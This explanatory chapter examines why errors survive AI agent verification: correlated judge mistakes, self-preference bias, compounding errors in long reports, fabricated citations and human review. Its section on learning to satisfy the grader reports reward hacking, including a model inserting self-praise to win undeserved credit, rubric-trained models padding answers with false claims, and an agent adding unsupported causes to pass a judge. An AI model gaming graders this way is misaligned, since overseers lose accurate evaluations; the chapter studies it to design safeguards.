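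## The errors that pass every check

A developer who runs all these checks will still deliver some wrong work. Residual error, the error that remains in output that passes every check, depends on how much each check misses and on whether different checks miss the same things.

### What one verifier lets through

DeepVerifier accepted 50 of the 90 answers in the GAIA-Web test, and 12 of those were wrong, according to the counts worked out earlier from Wan and colleagues' published rates. A user who received only accepted answers would get a wrong one 24% of the time, compared with 47% without the verifier, and would get no answer to 40 of the 90 questions.

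The result also depends on how often the agent is wrong to begin with. Let $e$ be the share of wrong answers, $m$ the share of those that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The error rate among accepted answers is

$$r = \frac{e\,m}{e\,m + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

For DeepVerifier, $m$ was about 0.29 and $f$ about 0.21. At those rates, about 4% of accepted answers would be wrong for an agent that errs 10% of the time, and 46% for an agent that errs 70% of the time. The 46% may be too low, since questions that are hard to answer are often hard to check too.

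Retrying doesn't remove this limit. If an agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, its accuracy tends towards the share of accepted answers that are right, 76% here. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between this share and the agent's own accuracy the "verifier gain" and treat it as the most that retries can add. For DeepVerifier it would be about 23 points. Its retry loop gained only about half of that on web questions, where accuracy peaked at 63.5%. One likely reason is that an agent repeats its mistakes, a problem Wan and colleagues note in other methods that run the same agent several times.

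### Adding a second check

Suppose 30% of outputs are wrong and two checks each miss 30% of the errors. If the misses are independent, $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 2.7\%$ of all outputs are wrong and pass both checks. If both checks miss the same errors, the second catches no additional errors and the share is 9%.

Real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. If $\phi$ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, the share of outputs that are wrong and pass both is

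$$e\,[\,m^2 + \phi\,m(1-m)\,].$$

With a correlation of 0.39, this is 5.2%, nearly twice what independence predicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that average correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families. Adding a second check also rejects more sound work. DeepVerifier rejected 21% of right answers, and two independent checks with that rejection rate would together block 37%.

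Kohli's main task resembles a claim check. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the formula is

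$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. However many similar judges a developer added, the panel would never be worth more than about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, practically the same as the best single judge.

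Some of these shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. The judges are also mostly older models. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on another task, choosing the better of two AI responses, so ambiguous sentences can't fully explain the shared errors.

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Replacing two checkers with more accurate ones could therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more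 likely to pass both.

When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

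Peng and colleagues found that three judges' errors on research reports overlapped by 16.1%. These judges were more independent than Kohli's panel, probably because the criteria were clearer, but they still shared more errors than chance would explain. If each judge was wrong on about 8% of cases, chance alone would produce an overlap of only 4% to 8%, depending on the counting method.

A second check should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that a verifier from a different model family improved results more than one from the agent's own family, and self-checking helped least. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or other models in their family had produced.

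Choosing a checker from a different company does not ensure that it will make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how alike 38 models' open-ended answers were by testing how well a compression program could shrink them together. It then compared the models' mistakes on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means chance, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. A developer could use such a test to choose a checker, but even the least similar pairs shared some mistakes.

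Two checkers can also make the same error because they read the same bad page, a problem none of these studies covers. If both open the installer's blog, both may accept the subsidy as the only cause of the fall in heat-pump sales, even if they run on different models. Sending one checker to the cited page and the other to official statistics may make them more independent than changing the model would.

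### Judges that favour their own model's work

The errors a judge shares with an agent are likely to be worst when both run on the same model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one.

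A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best. To rule this out, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven models. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding them does not protect against it.

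Precise criteria don't solve the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas or code passed a test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion if it was their own. GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, but was about 20 times as likely to pass failed code when it had written the code itself. The bias was much weaker on instructions about text, and statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. On a medical benchmark, five of the twelve were less lenient towards their own work than towards that of unrelated models.

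A panel of five judges reduced the bias without removing it. Pombal and colleagues also found more bias on criteria that penalize a fault than on those that reward a merit. The criterion that should detect the heat-pump report's long detour into energy policy is a penalty, so its judge should at least come from a different model family than the agent.

### Small error rates in long reports

Undetected errors add up over a long report just as false alarms add up over a long run. If each of 100 claims independently has a 1% chance of being wrong after all the checks, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. For 95% of such reports to be free of errors, no more than about one claim in 2,000 could be wrong. Claim checkers are far from this level. In the earlier example, GPT-5.4-mini left three unsupported claims in a report with 100 cited claims.

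Like false alarms, errors tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads the blog once may repeat the figure 36,000 in the summary, a table and the conclusion. This clustering would not change the average of one wrong claim per report.

The formula also treats all errors alike. A wrong publication date may do no harm, while the wrong sales figure undermines the whole explanation. It is therefore better to estimate the error rate separately for the claims the conclusion depends on. If there are five such claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one serious error is about 5%.

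### Learning to satisfy the grader

The errors described so far passed because a check happened to miss them. Training an agent on a grader's scores can make such misses more common, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including text that misleads the grader. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader gave it undeserved credit. Adding two grading criteria, including one that checked for such self-praise, solved that particular problem.

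Other ways of gaming a grader are less obvious. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. During training, one model graded the answers against rubrics. Three stronger judges separately graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their verdicts did not affect the training.

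Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how many of the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three stronger judges. With GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted text on the right topic that lacked the required claim.

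Training with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. The three strong judges compared the resulting medical model with the original. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, also without the rubric, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

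The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to whether an answer contained something, and less than 9% to whether it avoided faults or whether a statement was true. The model could raise its score by adding material, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. In effect, training against the rubrics moved the model off task, much as the heat-pump agent went off task when it filled half its report with energy policy.

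The judges without a rubric are also language models, so their preference for the original does not prove it was better. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once. Still, the result strengthens the case for negative weights and is a good reason to compare rubric scores regularly with overall judgements.

An agent can also learn to satisfy a grader within a single run, without any training. Suppose a judge rejects the heat-pump report because it names only one cause. The agent could add that "gas prices and weak construction may also have contributed" without looking for evidence, and the judge might mark the criterion as met. Each further round gives the agent more information about what the judge accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this, but the grader mistakes they found would make it possible.

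One safeguard is to keep some criteria, or a second judge, out of the feedback and use them only to test the final draft. If the score on the visible criteria rises while the hidden score stays flat or falls, the agent is probably tailoring its writing to them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a related idea by removing a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template, such as opening every answer with a list, receives less reward.

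Gaming also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating.

### Errors that reached publication

Several large organizations have published documents with false references. According to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI...*, GPTZero found that only five of the 45 citations in a report on AI agents by the consulting firm KPMG accurately pointed to real sources. Some of the rest were entirely made up, and others had garbled titles or the wrong authors.

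*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes similar cases in government. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, corrected a report in which, by one count, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong.

GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, so it has a commercial interest in finding such cases. It is also unknown which checks, if any, these documents went through, or whether a research agent wrote any of the text. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how well guardrails work. A simple program that looked up every reference would probably have caught many of the invented ones.

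Published scandals show which errors outsiders tend to discover, so they are likely to overrepresent fabricated references and underrepresent misread sources and one-sided explanations. Anyone can search for a cited paper and find that it does not exist. But to notice that a report had turned "by 40 per cent" into "to 40 per cent", a reader would have to open the source and compare the wording.

### People as the last check

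After such a case, organizations often promise that a person will review the work. The evidence on how well reviewers catch errors in polished reports is mostly indirect, and it isn't reassuring. GPTZero examined the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them, according to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026). All 53 had passed peer review. We can't tell from this what share of fabricated citations reviewers catch, because nobody counted the ones they noticed. Reviewers also don't normally look up every reference.

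Even reviewers who look closely at individual claims make mistakes, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did. In the DualGraph study, annotators approved almost everything when they saw the judge's verdict first.

Automatic checks can direct reviewers to suspicious passages, but they also produce false alarms. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested tools that look for fabricated or incorrect references. The tools wrongly flagged 4% to 70% of the sound references. The table applies some of their results to a hypothetical set of 1,000 references, ten of them false.

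| Checker | False references flagged | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's registered identifier (DOI) | 2 of 10 | 43 of 990 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 50 of 990 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 of 10 | 152 of 990 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 10 of 10 | 473 of 990 |

With Claude Opus 4.7, a reviewer would have to examine 161 flags to find nine false references. After so many false alarms, the reviewer may stop looking carefully. A tool that first compares each reference with databases, and passes only uncertain cases to a language model, did much better, catching 99% of false references and flagging under 4% of sound ones. But the researchers developed the tool alongside the benchmark and present the result as an upper bound.

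Developers should also give reviewers a random sample of accepted reports, including those that all the judges passed with high confidence, because flagged cases can't be used to find the errors that every check missed. If reviewers find no serious errors in 60 such reports, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 5%, assuming they notice every one. If they notice only 60% of them, the rate could be as high as 8%.

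Random sampling works less well within a single report. If one of 100 claims is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. The reviewer should instead check the claims that the conclusion depends on. In the heat-pump case, these are the three sales figures and the causes of the fall, which someone could compare with the association's release in a few minutes. The reviewer should also read the original request before the report and ask whether each section helps to answer it.

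Some cases should go to a person automatically:

- reports on which the judges disagree, or whose score is close to the pass mark;
- important claims that rest on a single source, especially a secondary one;
- claims that something does not exist or that a list is complete, since one page can rarely confirm them;
- reports that passed only after several rejections, because the agent may have learned what the judge accepts.

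If an error could be expensive or dangerous, a specialist should review the report even when none of these conditions applies.

The reviewer should see each important claim next to the exact words of its source, and should reach a verdict before seeing the judge's. A developer can test whether this works by planting errors in some reports and counting how many the reviewers find. These errors could include a changed figure, a missing cause or an irrelevant section. They should be as hard to spot as real ones, and the developer must remove them before anyone uses the reports.
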